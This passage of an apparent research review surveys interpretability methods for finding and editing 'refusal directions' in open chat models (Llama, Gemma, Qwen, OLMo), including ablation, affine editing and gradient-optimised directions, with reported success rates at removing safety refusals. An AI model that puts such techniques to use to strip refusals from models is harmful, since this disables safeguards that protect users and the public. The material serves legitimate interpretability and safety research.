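| Gemma 2 9B | 47% | 78% | 100% | 98% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 53% | 2% | 76% |

Gemma 2 27B is the clearest failure of the linear method, since neither the phrase-based rule nor COSMIC found a usable direction for it. With affine editing, however, COSMIC picked a direction at layer 21 that could both remove and induce refusal. The paper's limitations section states that affine editing couldn't remove refusal in this model, which is hard to reconcile with the 53%. The comparison doesn't include linear ablation of the layer 21 direction, so the problem may have been the choice of direction rather than the linear intervention.

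In the largest Llama and Qwen models, suppressing the direction worked well, but adding it induced fewer refusals than in smaller models from the same families. Siu and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent refusal differently. The 2024 induce scores fit this for Llama 3, where the 70B model scored far below the 8B, but not for Qwen, where the largest model scored highest. The researchers also added each vector at its original length and counted refusals by phrase matching, so a larger model might only need a longer vector, or might refuse in less standard words.

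Affine editing suppressed refusal better in both Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B, and linear editing did better in the other three. But COSMIC often selected a different layer or token position for each method. In Llama 3.1 8B the two layers were four apart, so the gain could be due to either the layer or the editing method. Gemma 2 9B gives a fairer comparison, since both directions come from the same token position and from neighbouring layers. The success rate there was 47% with linear editing and 78% with affine editing, a far larger difference than chance would explain with 512 test prompts.

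### Why zero may be the wrong target

Ablation treats a projection of zero as the absence of refusal. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that zero has no such special meaning. Typical activations often lie far from zero, so harmless prompts may have a sizeable projection on the refusal direction too. Their alternative, affine concept editing, replaces an activation $x$ with

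$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r + (\hat r \cdot \mu_{\text{harmless}})\,\hat r + \alpha r$$

The second term removes the existing projection, the third adds back the average projection of harmless prompts, and the last adds α times the difference-in-means vector $r$. Every activation's projection then equals the harmless average when α = 0 and the harmful average when α = 1, provided $r$ keeps its original length.

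Suppose harmless prompts project at 2 and harmful ones at 10, so that the vector has a length of 8.

| Intervention | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation, then adding the vector | 8 | 8 |
| Adding the vector | 10 | 18 |
| Affine editing, α = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Affine editing, α = 1 | 10 | 10 |

Ablation moves both harmful and harmless activations away from their normal values, while affine editing with α = 0 moves only the harmful ones. The difference is small here, but suppose the averages were 50 for harmless prompts and 58 for harmful ones. Ablation would shift harmless activations by 50, over six times the distance between the two sets, and the later layers would receive input unlike what they normally process.

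Ablating the refusal direction in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention, produced strings of random characters. Under affine editing with α = 0, the model wrote coherent text and no longer refused. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and concluded that ablation was too strong an intervention in this model, unlike in Llama 2. The paper illustrates the contrast with a single prompt.

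Marshall and colleagues tested ten models, using Llama 3 70B to judge whether each reply was a refusal. They wanted α alone to determine whether the model refuses, whatever the prompt. Affine editing came closer to this than plain addition, but in Llama 3 8B it needed α values of about −0.5 and 1.5 instead of 0 and 1. In the example above, those values would set the projections to −2 and 14, one below the lower average and the other above the higher one. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the vector may be flawed or that removing the projection may not erase all the information about refusal. The edit acts at only one layer, so later layers may also partly restore what it changes.

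The 2024 results limit the scope of this objection. Ablation barely disturbed ordinary text in those 13 models, which suggests that harmless projections on the selected directions were already near zero. When these projections are near zero, the third term almost vanishes and the two methods remove refusal in nearly the same way. But the selection rule favours such directions, because a candidate with a large harmless projection would probably fail the KL condition. The selected directions may therefore be unusual among the candidates.

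The difference between families may therefore depend on whether any good candidate has a small harmless projection. Wollschläger and colleagues found that most candidates in the Qwen2.5 models had large side effects, and Siu and colleagues found unusually similar harmful and harmless activations in Gemma 2 27B. Large shared components could explain both results, but only if they lie along the refusal direction. A researcher can check this by dividing the average harmless projection by the vector's length. This ratio is 0.25 in the first example and 6.25 in the second. A ratio well above 1 is a good reason to try affine editing.

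### Before and after alignment training

A base model has been trained to predict text but not to act as a chat assistant, so comparing its activations with the chat model's should show what the later training changed. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, points out that this comparison usually mixes the effect of training with the effect of prompt format, because researchers give the chat model its template and the base model plain text.

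Nakamura compared three pairs of models on 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts, and measured the shift from base to chat model in three ways:

1. The simple difference subtracts the base model's activations on plain text from the chat model's activations with the template.
2. The template-controlled difference gives both models the template.
3. The difference-in-differences also subtracts the average shift on benign prompts, which leaves only the change specific to harmful ones.

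For each version, Nakamura found the main direction of the shift, meaning the one that accounts for the most squared length, and compared it with the chat model's refusal direction. These are the absolute cosines, averaged over layers:

| Model | Simple | Template-controlled | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

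Using the same template hardly changes the cosines, because harmful and benign prompts share the largest remaining shift. Subtracting that shift raises the cosines sharply. The Qwen cosines vary widely around their average, with a peak of 0.80 at one layer.

The high cosines are partly built in. Rearranging the terms shows that the average difference-in-differences is

$$r_{\text{chat}} - r_{\text{base}}$$

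where each $r$ is that model's own difference in means between harmful and benign prompts. The refusal direction is the first term, so the cosine would be 1 for any model whose base version didn't distinguish the two sets at all. If $r_{\text{chat}}$ is (10, 0) and $r_{\text{base}}$ is (2, 1), the result is (8, −1), with a cosine of 0.99. If $r_{\text{base}}$ is (7, 4), the result is (3, −4), with a cosine of only 0.6. Qwen's lower value might therefore mean that its base model already separates harmful prompts strongly, rather than that refusal training spread the change over many directions.

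Nakamura also removed the leading directions of the template-controlled shift, at layers between about 45% and 70% of the network's depth. Removing three directions lowered refusals on 100 harmful prompts from 97% to 80% in Llama, from 96% to 54% in Qwen and from 99% to 0% in Gemma. Removing random sets of three directions had little effect. Eliminating refusals required removing one direction in Gemma, about ten in Qwen, and 20 over a wider range of layers in Llama.

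These numbers are not counts of refusal directions. In Llama, the top direction of the template-controlled shift has a cosine of only 0.34 with the refusal direction, so Nakamura was mostly removing something else. The 2024 study had also already stopped refusals in Llama 3 8B with one well-chosen vector. The Gemma result needs a check for damage to the model. Harmful and benign prompts share the shift, so removing it could set to zero a projection that is normally large, which is the problem Marshall and colleagues describe. Nakamura counted refusals by keywords, which would not detect a model that had started producing nonsense, and reports a cross-check with a judge model only for Llama.

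### How the wording of refusals shapes the direction

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers a reason why one direction can matter so much. Safety datasets contain many refusals that start with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". For the first token of each training reply, the gradient of the loss at the last layer is

$$g_i = -w_{r_i} + W p_i$$

where $w_{r_i}$ is the output vector of the correct first token, $W$ contains the output vectors of all tokens, and $p_i$ contains the model's predicted probabilities. Training moves activations against the gradient and therefore towards $w_{r_i}$. If every refusal starts with "I", every harmful prompt gets a push towards the same vector. With many different openings, the pushes point in different directions.

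Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is the total squared length of a set of vectors divided by their total squared length along the direction that captures the most of it. It equals 1 if all the vectors lie on one line. For the first tokens, it is one divided by the share of the most common token, so it is 1.25 if 80% of refusals start with "I" and 4 if refusals are split equally among four openings.

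The experiments used OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Labunets subtracted the average benign activation from each harmful one. Across seven sets of 60 prompts, the differences had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, so they were concentrated in a few directions. The changes that a training step on refusals would cause had similar stable ranks. At the middle layer where ablation worked, the average change also pointed along the refusal direction, but the other main directions matched less well.

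Labunets then fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. For each number of openings, the comparison used the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, the stable rank was higher and ablating a single vector removed fewer refusals.

This is better evidence than a comparison between existing models, because the questions stayed the same and only the refusals changed. But the experiment used only 40 questions, so a refusal rate near 60% has a standard error of about eight percentage points. The effect of ablation also depended on when training stopped. Labunets didn't test ablating several directions at once and considers varied wording alone unlikely to be a complete defence.

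It is less clear whether wording explains differences between families. In the 2024 study, Qwen's refusals had two usual openings and the other families' had one. If varied wording makes refusal harder to ablate, ablation should have worked slightly less well on Qwen, but Qwen's bypass scores were about the same as Llama 2's. This is a weak test of the idea because two openings are not much variety.

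### Base models

Two studies of OLMo models found at most a weak version of the refusal direction in the base model. This is evidence against the idea that refusal training only strengthens a direction the base model already has, because extracting the direction from the base model should then give nearly the same vector.

Labunets tried extracting a refusal direction from each released training stage of OLMo 2 1B. Ablation had almost no effect on the base model, but that model rarely refused, so the test could have missed a direction that was present but inactive. Adding the chat model's direction to the base model would be more informative. After the first round of fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the harmful prompts, and ablation reduced refusals. The effect grew in later stages, although the direction hardly changed.

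Reblitz-Richardson compared the base model's difference in means with the chat model's refusal direction in OLMo 3 7B, using 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.155. Only 5% of random directions with matching covariance exceeded 0.070, so the resemblance is probably real, but it is slight. Each direction had a split-half reliability of 0.99, so noisy estimates don't explain the low value. The resemblance didn't grow over 13 checkpoints from late in pretraining.

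The model's representation of moral content survived later training much better than the harmful-minus-harmless direction, with a cosine of 0.757 between the base and fine-tuned models, compared with 0.155. The paper exaggerates the difference by contrasting 0.155 with 0.999, a figure for moral content that compares checkpoints within pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson also measured refusal at a template token and moral content over ordinary text. The base model had probably learned little about that template token, which could account for some of the gap.

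Base models with a low cosine may still distinguish harmful prompts, but along another direction. If the base and chat vectors had equal lengths and a cosine of 0.155, the average difference-in-differences would have a cosine of about 0.65 with the refusal direction. If the base vector were half as long, that cosine would be about 0.88. Nakamura's results for Llama and Gemma fall between these values, so they are compatible with a base model that has a clear harm signal and only a weak refusal direction.

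### What refusal responds to in four models

Two models can both have a refusal direction but rely on different information to activate it. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, copying part of one request's activations into the other's forward pass and measuring how far the refusal projection moved. Restricting the copied part to directions for moral content shows how much of the change depends on those directions.

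In OLMo 3, 16 moral directions reproduced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgements but only 24% of the effect on refusal. A single harm direction did about as well for refusal, at 33%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, while the harm direction alone reproduced 59%. Refusal in Llama therefore seems to draw on broader moral information, which fits the earlier finding that ablating its refusal direction also made its moral judgements worse. Qwen2.5 7B fell in between, at 54% for refusal, but 19 pairs were too few to determine which pattern it followed.

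The evidence that OLMo and Llama differ is only suggestive. The OLMo result comes from 42 pairs, and a confidence interval for one measure of the gap between judgement and refusal includes zero. OLMo 3 also refuses much less often than Llama, refusing about 17% of the most severe requests in its test set. The models also differ in size, data and training, so the experiment can't identify which of these causes the difference.

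In all four models in the study, including GPT-OSS 20B, activations at the template token where Reblitz-Richardson measured refusal varied mainly within about 9 to 15 dimensions, out of thousands. Unrelated directions at such a token can therefore look similar by chance. In OLMo, 5% of random comparisons at this token had a cosine above 0.41, so a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 between two directions may be very little evidence that they are related.

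### Reasoning models, mixtures of experts and closed models

The procedure has worked on several newer chat models that reply directly. Epifantsev and colleagues extracted directions from Qwen3 8B at the last template token and from Llama 3.1 8B at the fifth-from-last token, and added and removed the directions as sanity checks. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* extends the result to Qwen3 4B, Phi-4 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2, so it holds beyond the five families in the 2024 study.

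For reasoning models, most of the evidence comes from Llama and Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Steering can change their refusals, but its success depends on whether the model writes new reasoning during the intervention. Reblitz-Richardson's experiments on GPT-OSS 20B also suggest that whether the model refuses isn't yet fixed at the end of the prompt. Inserting an argument that a request was harmful made the model refuse all seven benign requests tested, and inserting the opposite argument often made it comply with harmful ones. With only seven benign requests, the true refusal rate could be as low as 65%.

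GPT-OSS 20B is also a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each MLP with many alternatives, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The experts still add their output to the residual stream, so researchers can compute difference-in-means in the usual way. At the end of the instruction, the model's refusal direction had a cosine of 0.977 with its harm direction, but Reblitz-Richardson built the two from overlapping prompts. During the reasoning, where the prompts overlapped less, the cosine was 0.49. Both figures are correlational, so they don't establish how much the model's refusal depends on this direction. Researchers also can't separate the effects of reasoning from those of using experts by studying only one model.

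These studies include no comparable measurements for closed frontier models. The extraction needs internal activations, and outside researchers receive only the text of the replies. They can't substitute a direction from an open model, because its coordinates have no fixed meaning in another model's activation space. The developers have the access needed to run the same tests, including the affine version.

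## How the direction compares with those found by other methods

Difference-in-means uses only the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Other methods also use the spread of the activations or the model's replies, and they usually produce a different vector. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), a study of how models represent whether their reasoning is correct, compares the difference in means with a trained classifier's direction and with a direction optimised for its effect on the output. Researchers have used all three approaches to find refusal directions.

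### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each coordinate of an activation by a weight, adds the results, and predicts "harmful" if the total exceeds a threshold. Its weights form a vector, which researchers can ablate or add like any other direction. If the activations in both sets follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the weights that classify best are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1} r$, where $r$ is the difference in means. This is Sadeghi and Becker's formula with $\lambda = 0$.

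Suppose the harmless mean is (0, 0) and the harmful mean is (3, 1). Within each set, the first coordinate has a variance of 9, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Dividing each coordinate of (3, 1) by its variance gives (1/3, 1), which points along (1, 3). The cosine between (3, 1) and (1, 3) is 0.6, so the two directions are 53° apart.

| | Mean difference | Covariance-corrected |
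|---|---|---|
| Direction | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Distance between the means along it | 3.16 | 1.90 |
| Standard deviation within each set | 2.86 | 1.34 |
| Prompts classified correctly | 71% | 76% |
| Harmful mean after ablation | (0, 0) | (2.4, −0.8) |

The corrected direction classifies better, but ablating it leaves the two means 2.53 apart, 80% of the original distance. If refusal depends only on the first coordinate, a unit step along the mean difference raises that coordinate by 0.95, compared with 0.32 for a unit step along the corrected direction. If refusal depends only on the second coordinate, the figures are reversed. The mean difference is the better choice under Belrose's worst-case argument when a researcher doesn't know which case applies.

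The correction is also hard to estimate. With 256 prompts, the activations vary within the two sets along at most 254 dimensions, so a covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has no inverse. Probes therefore need regularisation, and the direction then depends on how much the researcher applies.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* measured the angle between the mean difference and a probe direction in Qwen3 1.7B, using 147 factual questions that the model declined to answer and 402 that it answered wrongly. At the last layer, the two directions had a cosine of 0.46, an angle of 63°. The mean difference lay close to the axis along which the wrongly answered questions varied most, while the probe direction separated individual questions better. These were refusals from lack of knowledge, and the standard search for a safety refusal direction excludes the last layer,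 so the angle could be quite different for safety refusals in the middle of the network.

The paper then compared the probe direction with one found by direct optimisation and one from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The three directions were 50° to 81° apart, but pushing the activations along any of them made the model begin most of its wrong answers with a typical refusal word. Only about a third of those replies became full refusals. Forcing the opening word without changing the activations produced the same share of full refusals, so the three directions may have little in common beyond their effect on the first word.

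### Removing several directions with INLP

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a probe, removes the probe's direction from every activation, and repeats this on what remains until no probe does much better than guessing. In the example above, the first round removes (1, 3), and the second removes (3, −1) because the means still differ along that direction. Ablating the mean difference makes the means equal in one step.

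In *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) compared INLP with difference-in-means on five open chat models. They tested nullspace projection, which removes the activations' components along the INLP directions, and counterfactual flipping, which moves the activations across the probes' boundaries. Flipping suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference-in-means direction did, but nullspace projection was consistently weaker. Using only the first few INLP directions kept most of the suppression, and the model still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

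Projection left the activations between the harmful and harmless clusters, whereas flipping put them in the opposite cluster. Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that the model may encode the absence of a concept differently from its opposite.

A simpler explanation, which also motivates affine concept editing, is that zero isn't the normal value for harmless prompts. If harmless activations have a value of −4 along some direction and harmful ones have a value of 4, projecting out the direction leaves both at 0, while flipping moves the harmful ones to −4. Affine editing would also move them to −4, using only one direction. Comparing INLP with affine editing would show whether flipping works because of the directions it uses or because of where it puts the activations.

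INLP also chooses directions by how well they separate the prompts. *Centered Ablation* (2026) found that the direction that separated the prompts best was the least effective to ablate.

### Optimising a direction by gradient descent

Wollschläger and colleagues build the causal tests into the search. Their method, refusal direction optimisation (RDO), starts with a random vector and adjusts it by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. It minimises three losses:

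- The ablation loss is low when the model, with the vector ablated, gives a target answer to a harmful prompt.
- The addition loss is low when the model, with the vector added at one layer, gives a target refusal to a harmless prompt.
- The retain loss is the KL divergence between the model's normal and ablated predictions on harmless prompts, averaged over 30 tokens.

The default weights are

$$L = L_{\text{ablation}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{addition}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

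These losses correspond to the bypass, induce and KL scores, but the standard method uses those scores only to choose among vectors it has already computed. The retain loss is stricter than the KL score, which covers only the first token of the reply.

The ablation and addition losses are both necessary. When the researchers trained a direction for Llama 3 8B on the addition loss without the ablation loss, ablating it succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with over 80% for a wide range of mixtures of the two losses.

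The researchers compared RDO with difference-in-means on seven models, using the same 1,184 harmful and 1,184 harmless training prompts. The success columns below give a judge model's score, as a percentage, for answers to JailbreakBench's harmful prompts with the direction ablated. The last two columns give the points lost on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

| Model | Success, means | Success, RDO | Points lost, means | Points lost, RDO |
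|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.6 | 79.9 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1 | 76.8 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.7 | 80.3 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53.1 | 53.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68.5 | 67.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.2 | 69.3 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.2 | 75.7 | 7.5 | 2.9 |

The two methods suppress refusal about equally well under ablation, with averages of 72.1 and 71.9. RDO does better when the researchers subtract the vector, averaging 69.9 compared with 65.9. Most of that gain comes from the smallest and largest Qwen models.

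RDO's clearest advantage is its smaller side effects. The average loss on TruthfulQA falls from 5.6 points to 3.1, and it falls in every model, even though the retain loss used everyday Alpaca prompts rather than TruthfulQA questions. So some of the damage from ablating the difference-in-means direction comes from that particular vector rather than from removing refusal itself. On MMLU, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered Llama 3 8B's score by 2.6 points, while RDO did not lower it. The MMLU results for the two Gemma models are less useful because they scored only 30.5 and 34.8 without intervention, not far above the 25 expected from guessing.

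RDO can also help when the standard search finds almost no usable directions. In Qwen2.5 7B, only one difference-in-means candidate both induced refusal and met the KL limit. With RDO, a researcher can choose the layer freely and give the retain loss more weight. In Qwen2.5 3B, raising that weight to 4 reduced side effects and barely lowered the success rate, but raising it further lowered the success rate sharply.

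RDO isn't an independent check on difference-in-means, because Wollschläger and colleagues generated its target answers and refusals by ablating and adding the difference-in-means direction. They also took the layer and the vector's length from that direction. RDO needs much more memory than difference-in-means because it computes gradients through the whole model, while difference-in-means needs only forward passes.

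### Cones of refusal directions

RDO starts from a random vector, so it can find more than one solution. Wollschläger and colleagues extended it to search for a cone in which every direction passes both causal tests. A cone here is the set of all sums of nonnegative multiples of several perpendicular vectors. For example, the cone of (1, 0) and (0, 1) contains every direction in the quarter-plane between them.

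"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" reports cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, each checked by ablating 256 directions sampled from it. More of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped sharply above four dimensions. The evidence is therefore much stronger for a two-dimensional cone than for a five-dimensional one.

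These results rule out a unique refusal direction, but a single direction may still be enough to control refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested whether using more directions improves control. They used three methods to extract sets of one, two, three and five directions from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, with 200 pairs of prompts. In both models, a single direction controlled safety refusals about as well as a larger set. Different methods found distinct directions that worked about equally well.

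The researchers got a different result for refusals of ordinary questions, which they produced by instructing the model to refuse everything. Even five directions failed to control these refusals reliably. But the researchers took the activations for these refusals from the end of a complete reply, and those for safety refusals from the end of the prompt. The failure might be partly due to taking the activations from the wrong position.

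Several directions, even perpendicular ones, can pass both the ablation and addition tests when the model makes only one decision. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two coordinates exceeds 5. Harmful prompts are at (4, 4), with a sum of 8, and harmless ones are at (0, 0). Ablating either coordinate of a harmful prompt leaves a sum of 4, and ablating any direction between the two axes leaves 4 or less, so the model complies. The difference in means is (4, 4), which has a length of 5.66. Adding a vector of that length to a harmless prompt along either axis gives a sum of 5.66, and any direction between the axes gives a larger sum, so the model refuses.

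This explanation works only for cones of up to two dimensions. Ablating a direction reduces the sum by a share equal to the direction's squared cosine with the diagonal (1, 1), and stopping refusals requires a reduction of at least 3/8. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions with any one line add up to at most 1, so at most two perpendicular directions can each reach 3/8. A higher refusal threshold makes ablation easier but addition harder, and no threshold allows three directions. Cones of three or more dimensions therefore need another explanation, such as interactions between layers or several separate mechanisms.

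### Orthogonal directions that affect each other

If two directions are orthogonal (perpendicular), removing one from an activation doesn't immediately change the activation's projection onto the other, but it can change that projection in later layers. Suppose an activation is (4, 0), and the next layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second, giving (4, 2). If a researcher ablates the first coordinate before that layer, the result is (0, 0), so the second coordinate is 0 instead of 2.

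Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of dependence in Gemma 2 2B between the difference-in-means direction and an RDO direction trained to be orthogonal to it. On 128 harmful prompts, ablating either direction reduced the activations' cosine similarity with the other in later layers, so the two directions partly depended on each other despite being orthogonal.

They therefore propose a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet this standard if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. To find such directions, the researchers add a fourth loss that penalises changes in these similarities over the first 90% of the layers.

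They found several directions that were approximately independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another. Ablating each one suppressed refusal more than ablating a random vector did, though the effect shrank with each new direction. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together suppressed more refusals, and four were needed to suppress more than the difference-in-means direction alone. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers worked no better than ablating one.

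Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms control refusal. Their evidence for independent representations is good, but separate representations can still feed into one decision. In the model that adds two coordinates, both could pass through the network without affecting each other, and refusal would still depend on their sum. They also trained all the directions on the same target replies, which they acknowledge may limit how distinct the mechanisms are.

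### Different kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal. These directions are far from parallel, but adding any of them with increasing strength made the model refuse more harmful and benign prompts, with nearly the same trade-off between the two. The wording of the refusals varied, with some directions leading the model to cite a policy and others leading it to ask for missing information or deflect the question.

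The differences were larger under ablation. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond its abilities or addressed to it as if it were human.

Both results would follow if each direction combined a shared part with a specific part. Suppose activations have three coordinates, where the first determines whether the model refuses and the other two determine how it words the refusal. Let the direction for safety refusals be (1, 1, 0) and the direction for incomplete questions be (1, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.5. Adding either direction raises the first coordinate by the same amount, so the refusal rates match and only the wording differs.

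Suppose an incomplete question produces the activation (4, 0, 4). Ablating the safety direction changes it to (2, −2, 4), so half of the shared part remains and the model may still refuse. Ablating the average of the two directions, (1, 0.5, 0.5), gives (0, −2, 2), which removes all of the shared part. It also removes all of the shared part from a safety refusal at (4, 4, 0). This could explain why a direction from all 11 kinds of prompt removed far more refusals than a direction from any single kind.

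Joad and colleagues found further support for this structure with sparse autoencoders. They identified the features that were active more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. Many of these features appeared across several kinds of refusal, and others were specific to one. Adding the average direction of the top ten features for any one kind of refusal again produced much the same trade-off.

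Son and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for knowledge-based and safety-based refusals, whose directions had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79. They also split each direction into a part shared by both and a perpendicular remainder. With each direction scaled to length one, the shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95. These lengths follow from the cosines, so they aren't additional evidence. If two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.79, the projection of each onto the line midway between them has a length of √((1 + 0.79)/2), or 0.95.

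Their probes transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than the other way around. Probes trained to tell safety refusals from their controls were 80 to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, about as accurate as on safety refusals. Probes trained on knowledge refusals were 95 to 96% accurate on knowledge refusals but only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues infer that the safety direction captures more of what the two kinds share. The type of classifier may also matter. The knowledge prompts often named fictional things, and a probe can rely on that cue because it separates the training prompts so well. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so the cosine between the two mean differences can't show such an asymmetry.

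Recognising that a question has no answer differs from declining to answer it. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) extracted a direction for recognising unanswerable problems. Its cosine with the safety refusal direction was 0.07 to 0.11 in Qwen2.5 chat models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In Mistral 7B and Qwen3 14B, a ten-dimensional subspace for the same recognition contained at most 3.4% of the refusal direction's squared length. These results are compatible with the much higher cosines in Son and colleagues' study, which used only questions that the models refused. The small overlap also suggests why a model might represent a problem as impossible and still try to solve it.

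### When to use another method

Difference-in-means is good enough for testing whether one direction can control a model's safety refusals. Ablating directions found by more elaborate methods hasn't suppressed refusals much more, and difference-in-means has fewer settings to choose. It is also the sensible starting point for RDO, which needs target replies.

RDO is worth the extra work if every difference-in-means candidate fails the KL limit, or if researchers need to separate the loss of refusal from damage to related abilities. The TruthfulQA results make it a good choice for studying how refusal relates to correcting false beliefs. It is also better for testing claims about several directions, because researchers can add a requirement of independence to the losses.

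A probe is usually better for monitoring, because its direction only has to classify activations, not affect the reply. INLP suits experiments on how much refusal depends on everything a linear classifier can detect, but those experiments should also include a comparison with affine editing. To cover several kinds of refusal, mixing the prompts, as Joad and colleagues did, is an easier first step than changing the method.
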